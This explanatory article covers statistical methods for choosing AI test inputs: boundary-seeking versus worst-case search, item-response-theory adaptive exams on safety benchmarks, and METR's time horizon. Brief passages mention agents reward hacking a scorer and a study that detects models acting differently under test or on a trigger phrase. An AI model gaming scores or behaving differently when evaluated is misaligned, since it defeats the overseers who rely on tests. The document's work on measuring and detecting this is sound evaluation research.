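# Testing AI models where they succeed about half the time

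## Two ways to choose test inputs

Testing an AI model means giving it inputs (exam questions, programming tasks, requests it ought to refuse) and recording how it does. Testers can't try every input, so they need a rule for choosing. In a boundary-seeking test, the tester prefers inputs on which the model succeeds about half the time. In a worst-case search, the tester looks for the inputs on which the model fails most often, or does the most harm when it fails. Exam designers, machine-learning researchers and safety testers have all used boundary-seeking tests, for many of the same reasons. People who attack a model's safeguards usually use worst-case search.

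The choice matters most when a tester can afford only a few runs. This is usually the case with AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) was about $800, and that a single task could cost $32. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over a harder coding benchmark cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. In *Video2World* (2026), where coding agents build interactive simulations from video, one attempt by Fable-5.1 or Claude Opus 5 cost about $14. At that price, $280 buys twenty attempts. The tester can try twenty different tasks once each or two tasks ten times each, but has to choose the tasks either way.

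### Success probability

Both rules depend on the success probability, p, which is the chance that a given model succeeds on any one run of a given input. In a safety test, success means a safe response, so p might be the chance that the model refuses a dangerous request.

Ordinary software testing could mostly do without p. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) modelled a program as a function that always returns the same result for the same input, so p is either 0 or 1. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same input can therefore produce a success on one run and a failure on the next, with nothing changed in between.

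A single pass or fail gives very little information about the success probability p. With k successes in N runs, the usual estimate of p is k/N, and its standard error, or typical error, is √(p(1−p)/N). At p = 0.5, six runs give a standard error of about 0.20, so the observed success rate can easily be near 30% or 70%. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) used 40 runs for each pairing of model and input, which reduces the standard error to 0.079. Halving the error always takes four times as many runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off between breadth and depth, where a tester can run many prompts once each or fewer prompts many times.

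Safety tests have often used many prompts but collected only one response to each. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much variation this misses by sending 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, twenty times each. Depending on the model, the decision changed between runs for 18% to 28% of the prompts. Some of this variation comes from the design, because the twenty runs combined four temperatures with five random seeds. But the decision still changed for about one prompt in ten at temperature zero, where chance should play no part. Larsen suspects rounding differences in the graphics chips. Strictly, then, p depends on the model's settings as well as the model.

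Larsen also found that a single run agreed with the majority verdict of all twenty 92.4% of the time. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds because a majority verdict doesn't preserve p. The verdict is "refuses" whether the model refused in eleven of the twenty runs or in all of them.

### Two scores, five inputs

The simplest worst-case search scores each input by its chance of failure, 1−p, and looks for the highest score. If some failures matter more than others, the score is the chance of failure times the harm a failure does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) likewise calculates its safety measure by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches, keeping frequency and severity separate until the last step.

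Boundary-seeking gives each input a learnability score of p(1−p), where p is the probability that the model succeeds on that input. The score is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, and highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. It equals the variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome, and *No Regrets* (2024) describes it as a measure of how inconsistent an agent's performance is. The score favors inputs with uncertain results because a tester learns almost nothing from a result they could have predicted.

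Take five inputs for the same model.

| Success probability p | Worst-case score 1−p | Boundary score p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Worst-case search picks the input with p = 0.02, which the model almost always gets wrong. Boundary-seeking picks the input with p = 0.5 and ranks the 0.02 input fourth, well below one that the model gets right nine times in ten. The exact formula makes little difference to this ranking. Wang and colleagues reward their search with 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which also peaks at p = 0.5 and puts the five inputs in the same order. Their reward falls faster away from the peak, so the 0.3 input keeps only 60% of the top score, compared with 84% under p(1−p). Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p−1)², which equals 1 − 4p(1−p), so the inputs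 that score highest in a boundary-seeking test are the ones on which the agent scores lowest for consistency.

Weighting failures by harm can change the order of the worst-case column. Suppose a failure on the 0.999 input means that an agent deletes a customer's database, and count that as 10,000 units of harm, against one unit for a failure on any other input. The expected harm per run is then 10 for the 0.999 input and at most 0.98 for the others. A search that counts harm therefore ranks the 0.999 input first, while boundary-seeking ranks it last.

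The table assumes that the tester already knows p, but in practice the tester has to estimate it. The two objectives also differ in how many runs they need. A single run on the 0.02 input exposes a failure 98% of the time, which is usually enough for a worst-case search. A single run cannot reveal a boundary input, because it puts the estimate of p at 0 or 1, and p(1−p) is zero at both. With N runs, the score computed from the estimate averages (N−1)/N of its true value, which is half for two runs and nine tenths for ten. A tester looking for boundary inputs must therefore run each input several times or use a statistical model that predicts p from results on other inputs.

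At least four fields use the half-success idea. *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade* (2025) explains that adaptive exams match each question's difficulty to the current estimate of the examinee's ability, so that the chance of a correct answer approaches one half. In active learning, an algorithm requests human labels for the examples on which its predictions are closest to even odds. Some designers of training curricula pick levels that an agent sometimes solves but has not mastered, as in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), while others pick levels with high regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the one the agent gets. In red teaming, testers try to provoke unwanted behaviour. Most automated methods maximise the attack success rate (the share of attempts that provoke it), but Wang and colleagues look for harmful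 requests that the model refuses about half the time.

### Two meanings of half

A model that succeeds half the time may succeed on half its attempts at each task, or it may always succeed on half of the tasks and always fail the rest. Both kinds of model score about 50 on a single pass over a hundred tasks.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a model's pass-or-fail results into two parts. One is the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others. The other is the average variance between runs of the same question, which equals the average of p(1−p) over the questions. At an overall score of 50%, the total is always 0.25. All of it lies between runs for the inconsistent model, and between questions for the model with a reliable half. Running the same hundred questions again therefore distinguishes the two models,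 because the reliable model scores exactly 50 every time, while the inconsistent model's score moves by about five points from one pass to the next.

Real agents fall in the middle. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, reports a 50% time horizon for each agent. This is the length of task, timed on skilled humans, at which METR predicts even odds of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says this means something between succeeding every time on half of such tasks and having a half chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If p were 0.5 on every mixed task, two thirds of the variance would be between tasks and one third between runs.

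Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, sort tasks the same way, into consistently solved, inconsistently solved and never solved. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of their desktop tasks and all ten times on about 36%, which leaves about 42% in the inconsistent group.

Retrying helps an inconsistent agent, provided someone can recognise a good result. At p = 0.5, ten independent attempts produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. If the agent always fails certain tasks, retrying doesn't help, and the operator needs to identify those tasks and can then keep the agent away from them. A consistent failure suggests a missing skill, whereas Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that an inconsistent one may come from an ambiguous instruction that the agent interprets differently from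 run to run.

The difference is even greater in a safety test. If a model refuses each dangerous request half the time, someone who asks five times has about a 97% chance of getting an answer. If it always refuses half of the dangerous requests and always answers the others, repeating a request doesn't change the result, and the developer has a definite list of topics to fix. A boundary-seeking test would find many useful inputs for the first model and none for the second, where every input scores zero even though the average refusal rate is exactly one half.

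A table of successes per input seems safer than a single summary number. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into a systematic part and a part that varies between runs, and reports the varying part as a share of the whole. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that whenever a model's most common answer is correct, the formula counts all of the question's error as variation. A question that the model misses once in a thousand runs then gets the same incoherence score as one it misses four times in ten. The original measure pools the questions before dividing, which gives rare misses less weight but doesn't fix the problem.

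Exam theory has a version of this ambiguity. Holland (1990) reviews two readings of the probability of a correct answer: either the examinee's own response is random, or the probability is the share of examinees of equal ability who answer correctly. It is hard to find out which reading fits people because, as Wang notes, a person cannot completely forget having seen the question. But a tester can restart a language model with no memory of the question as often as the budget allows.

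### What a test can be for

Neither objective is better in general, because people run tests for different purposes. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) warns that one evaluation may serve several purposes with conflicting design priorities. Five of those purposes matter here.

Inputs that a model gets right about half the time (p near 0.5) are best for locating its ability on a scale of difficulty. In the simplest statistical model of exams, these inputs have the highest Fisher information, which is the amount one answer is expected to narrow the estimate of ability.

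The tester may instead want only to rank several models. A task that every model passes doesn't help rank them, so the useful tasks are those on which the models' results differ. Ndzomga treats ranking and score estimation as distinct problems, because a small set of tasks can rank agents correctly but give poor estimates of their scores on the full benchmark. Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. These rates are calculated across many agents, so a task can have a 50% pass rate even if each agent always passes it or always fails it.

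Worst-case search is designed for a different task, finding a failure, where a single counterexample is enough. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which covers physical machines controlled by software, calls this task falsification and distinguishes it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure.

Estimating how often failures occur requires inputs that resemble real use, and neither objective supplies them. If 99% of requests behave like the 0.999 input in the table and 1% like the 0.02 input, the model fails on about 1.1% of requests. A tester who looked only at the worst input would see a 98% failure rate, and one who looked only at boundary inputs would see about 50%. Both figures depend more on how the inputs were chosen than on the model. The alternative, which Frankl and colleagues call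 operational testing, is to draw inputs from the distribution expected in service and wait for failures to occur. Broadwater raises the same problem with adversarial probing of language models, which adapts to particular prompts and so gives no interpretable failure frequency for a whole category of risk.

The last purpose is to improve the model, and the best inputs for that depend on how it is improved. Developers who repair failures by hand need examples of failures, and worst-case search provides them. But Frankl and colleagues show that the method that finds the most failures may not lead to the most reliable program, because developers can end up repairing failures that users would hardly ever meet. A model that learns by trial and error also needs some successes. *No Regrets* interprets the factor p in p(1−p) as the chance that an attempt gives the agent a positive experience to learn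 from, and the factor 1−p as the agent's remaining room to improve. The model has a lot of room to improve on the 0.02 input, but only 1 attempt in 50 succeeds.

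## Adaptive exams built on item response theory

An adaptive exam keeps the chance of a correct answer near one half by giving a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. This requires a single scale for candidates' ability and questions' difficulty, which item response theory provides. Exam designers have relied on the theory for decades, and AI testers now use it too, treating language models as the candidates and benchmark prompts as the items (an item is one question, prompt or task).

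### The two-parameter model

The most common version gives the chance that a model passes an item as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. An item's difficulty is the ability at which P, the model's chance of passing, is exactly 0.5. METR's 50% time horizon applies the same idea to the length of tasks. A model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time if a = 1 and 95% of the time if a = 3.

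This P differs slightly from the success probability p, which describes repeated runs by one model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models, using one response from each model to each item at temperature zero. With such data, P is closer to the second of Holland's two readings, the share of equally able candidates who pass. When the team collected responses again from some of the same models, the verdict changed on a median of 2.8% of items in one benchmark and 25% in another. An adaptive exam can therefore aim for P = 0.5 and still choose items on which the model's result hardly varies from run to run.

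### What one answer is worth

An item's Fisher information, or how much its answer should narrow the estimate of θ, follows from the formula for P. Let x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The log-likelihood of the answer is

ℓ(θ) = x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P).

The slope of the logistic curve is dP/dθ = aP(1 − P). Differentiating ℓ and substituting this slope leaves

dℓ/dθ = a(x − P).

This is the gap between the actual answer and the predicted one, multiplied by the item's discrimination. Fisher information is the variance of this quantity over the possible answers. Since x has variance P(1 − P), the information is

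I = a²P(1 − P).

Since P(1 − P) = 1/4 − (P − 1/2)², the information peaks at P = 0.5, where it equals a²/4. When a = 1, the information is P(1 − P), the same formula as the learnability score p(1 − p).

The most useful results are also the noisiest. In the general formula, I = (dP/dθ)²/(P(1 − P)), the denominator is the noise, which is greatest when P is one half and reduces the information there. But the slope of the curve is also greatest there, and squaring it more than offsets the noise. With a = 1, one extra unit of ability raises P from 0.5 to 0.73 on a half-success item, but only from 0.999 to 0.9996 on an easy one. A pass on the easy item is nearly certain at either ability, so it gives very little evidence about which is right.

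Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.5 requires total information of 4. An item with a = 1 contributes 0.25 if the model passes it half the time, so 16 such items are enough. If the model passes it 99.9% of the time, the item contributes about 0.001, so the tester needs about 4,000 items, which would produce about four failures. For a model that nearly always passes, the total information is roughly the expected number of failures times a², because P(1 − P) is almost the same as 1 − P when P is close to 1.

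Because of the factor a², choosing the items with success rates nearest to one half is exactly right only when all the items discriminate equally well. An item with a = 3 that the model passes 97% of the time provides 0.26 units of information, slightly more than the 0.25 from an item with a = 1 that it passes half the time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within every safety benchmark they fitted, which makes about a hundredfold difference in information at the same P.

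Guessing moves the target too. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use a three-parameter model with a floor c, the chance that even a very weak model passes:

P = c + (1 − c)L, where L = σ(a(θ − b)).

The general formula then gives I = a²(1 − c)L²(1 − L)/P. For a multiple-choice question with four options, c is about 0.25, and information peaks at L = 1/√3, or 0.577, which makes the best target P ≈ 0.68. This target is above 0.5 because a larger share of passes on easier items comes from ability rather than luck. Even at this target, guessing reduces the peak information from 0.25 to 0.155 (with a = 1), so reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes 26 items instead of 16. A tester who ignored guessing and aimed for P = 0.5 would need 36.

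The value of the extra parameter depends on the benchmark. Li and colleagues got mixed results on five capability benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a floor improved the fit on only one of eight safety benchmarks, HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests. They suggest this may be because the automated judge is lenient on some items, which has the same effect as a lucky guess.

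### The adaptive loop

Before the first exam, the tester runs a set of existing models on every item and fits a and b to the results, a step called calibration. The exam for a new model then goes as follows.

1. Start with an ability estimate, usually zero, which is about the average of the calibration models.
2. Calculate the information of every unused item at the current estimate, and pick the item with the most.
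3. Run the model on that item and record a pass or a fail.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
5. Stop if the budget has run out or the standard error is small enough. Otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose the tester starts with a standard error of 1 and all items have a = 1. The first item has difficulty 0, and the model passes. The ability estimate rises to 0.40 and the standard error falls to 0.90, so the next item has a difficulty of about 0.40. If the model fails it, the estimate drops to 0.07, but the standard error still falls, to 0.82. The starting assumption matters early on because, without it, the best-fitting ability after a single pass would be infinite.

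Adaptive exams differ in how they choose items and when they stop. Li and colleagues choose at random among the five most informative items, so that the exam doesn't overuse a few of them. They also set a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500, whatever the standard error. After calibrating on more than 3,000 models, they needed an average of 41 out of 5,600 items from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, to reach a standard error of 0.1.

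That standard error was too small. It implies an average error of about 0.08, but the estimates differed from those based on all the items by an average of 0.157. The difference was about as large on another benchmark, WinoGrande, but only 0.064 on TruthfulQA. One likely reason the standard error was too small is that its formula treats the fitted item parameters as exact.

### Fluid Benchmarking

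Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this loop to follow language models through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They calibrated a separate scale for each of six benchmarks, using 102 models from a public leaderboard. They then tested between 61 and 94 saved checkpoints from each of six other models, for a total of 2,802 checkpoint-benchmark pairs.

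The experiment separates two changes that adaptive exams usually make together: choosing items adaptively and scoring answers as an ability estimate. One control used random items and ordinary accuracy. Another used random items but scored the answers as an ability estimate, so it differed from Fluid Benchmarking only in how the items were chosen. The team measured validity by rank distance, which is how far a checkpoint's estimated rank on one benchmark is from its accuracy rank on another benchmark of the same skill. They measured noise by how much the score jumps between checkpoints, where a steadily rising curve scores about 1, and lower values are better on both measures.

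| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Noise, 10 items | Noise, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With ten items, the ability estimate contributes more to the gain in validity than the choice of items does. With 500 items, choosing them adaptively improves validity by only 0.1 but still cuts the noise by more than half. The main benefit of using items that a model answers correctly about half the time is thus a steadier measurement, which is consistent with the mathematics. The method also suits pretraining unusually well, because a model goes from near-random guessing to competence and no fixed set of items fits the whole range. Measuring one model to a set precision on HellaSwag took about 20 items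 early in training and more than 80 midway.

Fluid Benchmarking also avoids faulty questions. On the knowledge test MMLU, random sets of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive sets. When the answer key is wrong, strong models fail the item about as often as weak ones, so the item has low discrimination and the adaptive loop rarely selects it.

### Six safety benchmarks

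Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They counted a safe response as a pass and called θ a "latent safety ability". For each benchmark, they held out ten models at random, calibrated on the rest, and checked whether a short exam ranked the ten as the full benchmark did. They repeated this 70 to 100 times and measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

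The table shows how many items the adaptive exam had used when it first reached an agreement of 0.90, and the agreement of a random set of the same size.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items needed | Adaptive agreement | Random agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
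| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The savings, which range from 80% on SimpleSafety to 99.9% on AIR-Bench, are real but easy to overinterpret. If a ranking of ten models swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on, its correlation with the true order is still 0.94. An agreement of 0.90 reliably separates safe models from unsafe ones, but not the best from the second best.

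Random selection did at least as well on two benchmarks. On HarmBench, it matched the adaptive exam almost from the start, which Spagliardi and colleagues attribute to small differences between the models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used more models and measured errors in the score instead of the ranking. They found that about ten adaptive items gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones on three benchmarks, including HarmBench. The advantage faded quickly, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of their eight benchmarks.

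The adaptive exam's failure on SafetyBench is more interesting. With 19 items, adaptive selection reached about 0.71 and random selection 0.46. But random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive exam was still at 0.82 with 3,000. Random items scored with the same fitted item parameters reached 0.97, so the problem is the choice of items, not the ability estimate. Holding out ten of the 29 models left only 19 to calibrate 11,435 items. With so few models, some items will look highly discriminating by chance, and a rule that favors high discrimination will pick them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the adaptive exam worked on WMDP with equally few models.

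Random selection is hard to beat because large benchmarks contain a lot of repetition. On AIR-Bench, it matched the adaptive exam at about 50 items, once the adaptive exam had used up the few items with high discrimination. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also finds that random subsets often reproduce benchmark results well, but that they are unstable, so a tester who draws only one subset may get one that reproduces the results poorly.

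### Scores between zero and one

Many tasks have no clear pass or fail. A summary or a translation usually gets a score between 0 and 1. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended the method to such scores by predicting a mean score μ from the same logistic curve and letting the scores vary around it with variance kμ(1 − μ), where k measures noise. The information is then

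I = μ(1 − μ)/k + (1 − 2μ)²/2.

The first term peaks at a mean score of one half, as before. The second is zero there and largest at the extremes, because the amount of scatter now also carries information. The first term dominates when k is below one half. With noisier scores, the formula instead ranks items with very high or very low expected scores highest. The preference for one half therefore depends on how the scores behave. Balkır and colleagues use only the first term. This leaves the order of the items unchanged on eight of their nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, and they found that adding the second term made results unstable on the ninth.

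They also changed the stopping rule to suit comparisons between models. The exam ends when each model can be confidently placed above or below its neighbours in the ranking, so most of the testing goes to close competitors. With about 2% of the items, the rankings had an average Kendall correlation, another measure of rank agreement, of 0.75 with those from the full datasets, against 0.62 for random items and 0.71 for a fixed set of discriminating items. Random selection was slightly better on two of the nine combinations. When the method placed one model confidently above another, it was right 99% of the time, but it declared a tie for about half of the pairs. Calibration also costs money, and the savings cover that cost only after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset.

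### What the scale assumes

A single θ makes sense only if one underlying trait explains most of the results, and for safety it doesn't. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each of their eight benchmarks and found that one common factor explained 47% of the variance between models. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a high score on one safety benchmark often went with a low score on another. When the team reversed the sign of the excessive-refusal benchmark before averaging all eight, the rank agreement from 25 random items rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than they got from any item-selection method they tried.

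A single scale fitted across several benchmarks can also hide a decline on one of them. The language model Amber-6.7B becomes less truthful as pretraining goes on. But when Hofmann and colleagues fitted one scale across all six benchmarks, Amber's estimated ability on the truthfulness items rose, because the fit gave most weight to items that followed the general trend. They went back to a separate scale for each benchmark.

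Assuming a single trait can also make adaptive exams less accurate for agents. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent at Meta, using 574 past runs of a 519-question benchmark. A one-trait adaptive exam estimated the full score less accurately than random questions did at every length tested from 10 to 75 questions, and was clearly more accurate only above 100. A version with several traits was more accurate than random selection at every length tested, and with 200 questions its estimate was off by 1.03 percentage points on average.

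The fitted parameters also depend on which models are used for calibration. Difficulty and discrimination describe how an item behaved among those models, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating them as properties of the item itself. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other on the AdvBench benchmark, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding assumptions that pull extreme values towards the average raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

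The problem is worst for new models that are better than all the old ones. Hofmann and colleagues note that items no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, even if some are harder than others. A stronger model quickly reaches these items, and from then on the exam can't use difficulty to choose between them. Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones, and the error in estimated ability rose from 0.084–0.120 to 0.126–0.162. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different method, which predicts a model's performance from paired comparisons with reference models. Removing the stronger reference models harmed the predictions much more than removing the weaker ones.

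Some researchers doubt that testers need item response theory. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions whose results help predict the total score without duplicating one another's information, then estimate the total by regression. Their fixed question sets gave smaller errors than the item-response methods they compared, except when very few calibration models were available. They didn't include a fully adaptive exam in the comparison.

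### The score on the chosen items

In a well-run adaptive exam, unlike an ordinary one, strong and weak models both pass about half of their items, but the stronger models get harder items. You can therefore learn almost nothing about a model's score on the full benchmark from its raw pass rate. She and Lin make this point and use a standard correction. They add the actual results on the questions they ran to the predicted P for each question they didn't run, then divide by the total number of questions.

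In a safety benchmark of 1,000 items with equal discrimination, P might be 0.999 on 900 items and 0.5 on the other 100. A 40-item adaptive exam would draw only from those 100, and the model would pass about half. The correction turns this into an estimated pass rate of about 94.9% on the whole benchmark, which is right if the predictions are accurate.

But the exam did not include any of the 900 easy items. If the model fails 1% of them instead of 0.1%, it would fail about nine instead of one, and its true score would be 94.1%. The corrected score would still be 94.9%. This error of 0.8 points is smaller than the average error of the best method in She and Lin's study at 200 questions, so the short exam would look accurate by the usual standard. Yet the score would not reflect a tenfold rise in the failure rate on items that the model was supposed to handle safely.

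### Items that nearly every model passes

Adaptive exams rarely use such items, and testers often remove them beforehand. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items on which all the models got the same result. For their fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues dropped items whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. With at most 82 models, this also removes only items on which every model got the same result, because one different result raises the variance above 0.01. Li and colleagues also dropped items with an average accuracy above 95%. With 3,000 models, that could remove an item that more than a hundred of them failed.

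Leaving out items that nearly every model passes has little or no effect on a ranking. In a safety test, however, such an item is often a request that nearly every model refuses, and some of these requests may be among the most dangerous in the benchmark. If a new model complies with one, the developer needs to know, whatever the model's rank. Fisher information does not account for harm. Spagliardi and colleagues also reduced graded verdicts to safe or unsafe before fitting, so a mild lapse and a severe one count the same.

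The exam can also miss failures on prompts with low discrimination. If a certain kind of prompt gets past half of all models, whether or not they are otherwise safe, the success rate is one half at every ability. The fitted curve is then nearly flat, and the exam avoids the prompt for the same reason it avoids a mislabelled question. A short exam also covers fewer kinds of risk. AIR-Bench sorts its prompts into 314 risk categories, and an exam of six items can touch at most six.

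Easy items can also expose a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for response patterns that would be improbable at a model's estimated ability, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. The check caught 90% of runs in which they told models to be especially cautious in one category of harm, and 97% of runs in which they told models to be especially cautious whenever a trigger phrase appeared. It also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, and it caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout. The check needs items with predictable results, because if every item had P = 0.5, all patterns of passes and fails would be equally likely and none could look suspicious.

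In fairness, these exams were designed to rank models with fewer items. Spagliardi and colleagues measure agreement with the full benchmark's ranking, and Balkır and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a benchmark reflects a model's true capabilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state that a shortened test does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. The full benchmark would often be poor evidence about rare failures too, since it usually runs each item only once. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest using the resources saved for wider coverage, and a tester could also use them to repeatedly run the dangerous requests that the exam leaves out.

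The objection applies when someone uses the short exam to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. She and Lin caution that accurate scores and rankings don't directly measure whether a test would catch a regression (a change that makes the agent worse) or lead to the same release decision as the full benchmark. They deployed fixed subsets instead of the adaptive exam, mainly because fixed subsets are simpler to run and give every version of the agent the same questions. They also recommend running the full benchmark from time to time.

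## The 50% time horizon

An adaptive exam places a model on a scale with no everyday units, so an ability of 1.3 means little to anyone who hasn't seen the items. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which expresses the half-success point in hours. An agent with a five-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours. People often misread this as the time the agent can work alone, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

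### Tasks, timings and the fitted curve

METR's estimates in the first half of 2026 are based on 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score each attempt as a pass or a fail.

To find a task's length, METR hires skilled professionals, gives them the same instructions as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. The professionals start each task without background knowledge of the project. Someone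 who already knew the project would usually be quicker, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new hire's time.

The agent then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. Staff look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, and h and β are the values that best fit the agent's record. When t = h, the chance of success is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

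METR's model is the item response model used in adaptive exams, with two changes. It uses the time a task takes humans as the task's difficulty instead of a fitted value, and it has a slope for each agent instead of each item. METR also weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of twenty similar tasks counts as much as about 4.5 unrelated ones.

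In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026), Thomas Kwa of METR explains that its staff mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. METR therefore favors tasks near the limit of models' abilities when it writes them, but it doesn't then pick tasks to suit each agent, as an adaptive exam does for each test taker.

### Other reliability levels

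A user who needs a success rate other than one half can set P(t) equal to the required rate p and solve for t:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the slope β has no effect and t = h. At every other value of p, t depends on β. Two agents that both have a 50% horizon of five hours will therefore have different horizons at other success rates if their slopes differ.

| Required success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
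|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 hours | 50 hours |
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 75 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 8.5 seconds |

The two agents have the same 50% horizon, but on tasks that take a person five minutes, the first fails about once in 60 attempts and the second about once in 13. The second agent does better on very long tasks, which may matter more to a user who can check the results and discard bad ones.

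Real agents have slopes in this range. METR's figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.8 and a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, which implies a β of 0.6 and a 99% horizon of 19 seconds. The two models' horizons shouldn't be compared literally, because the estimates come from different versions of the test and the 99% figures depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. On these figures, the newer model's horizon is five times as long at 50% but shorter at 99%.

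### Why the middle is easiest to estimate

One reason to report the 50% horizon is that an error in β affects it least. If β is estimated as 0.6 when the true slope is 1, the 99% horizon in the table comes out about 21 times too short, but the 50% horizon doesn't change.

The other reason is that Fisher information peaks at one half, as it does in an adaptive exam. If METR ran an agent once on each of n unrelated tasks of about the right length, the total information would be nβ²p(1−p), which gives

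standard error of ln t ≈ 1/(β√(n p(1−p))).

With β = 1 and 50 tasks, the typical error in the 50% horizon is a factor of about 1.3. Matching that precision would take 78 tasks at 80% and more than 1,200 at 99%.

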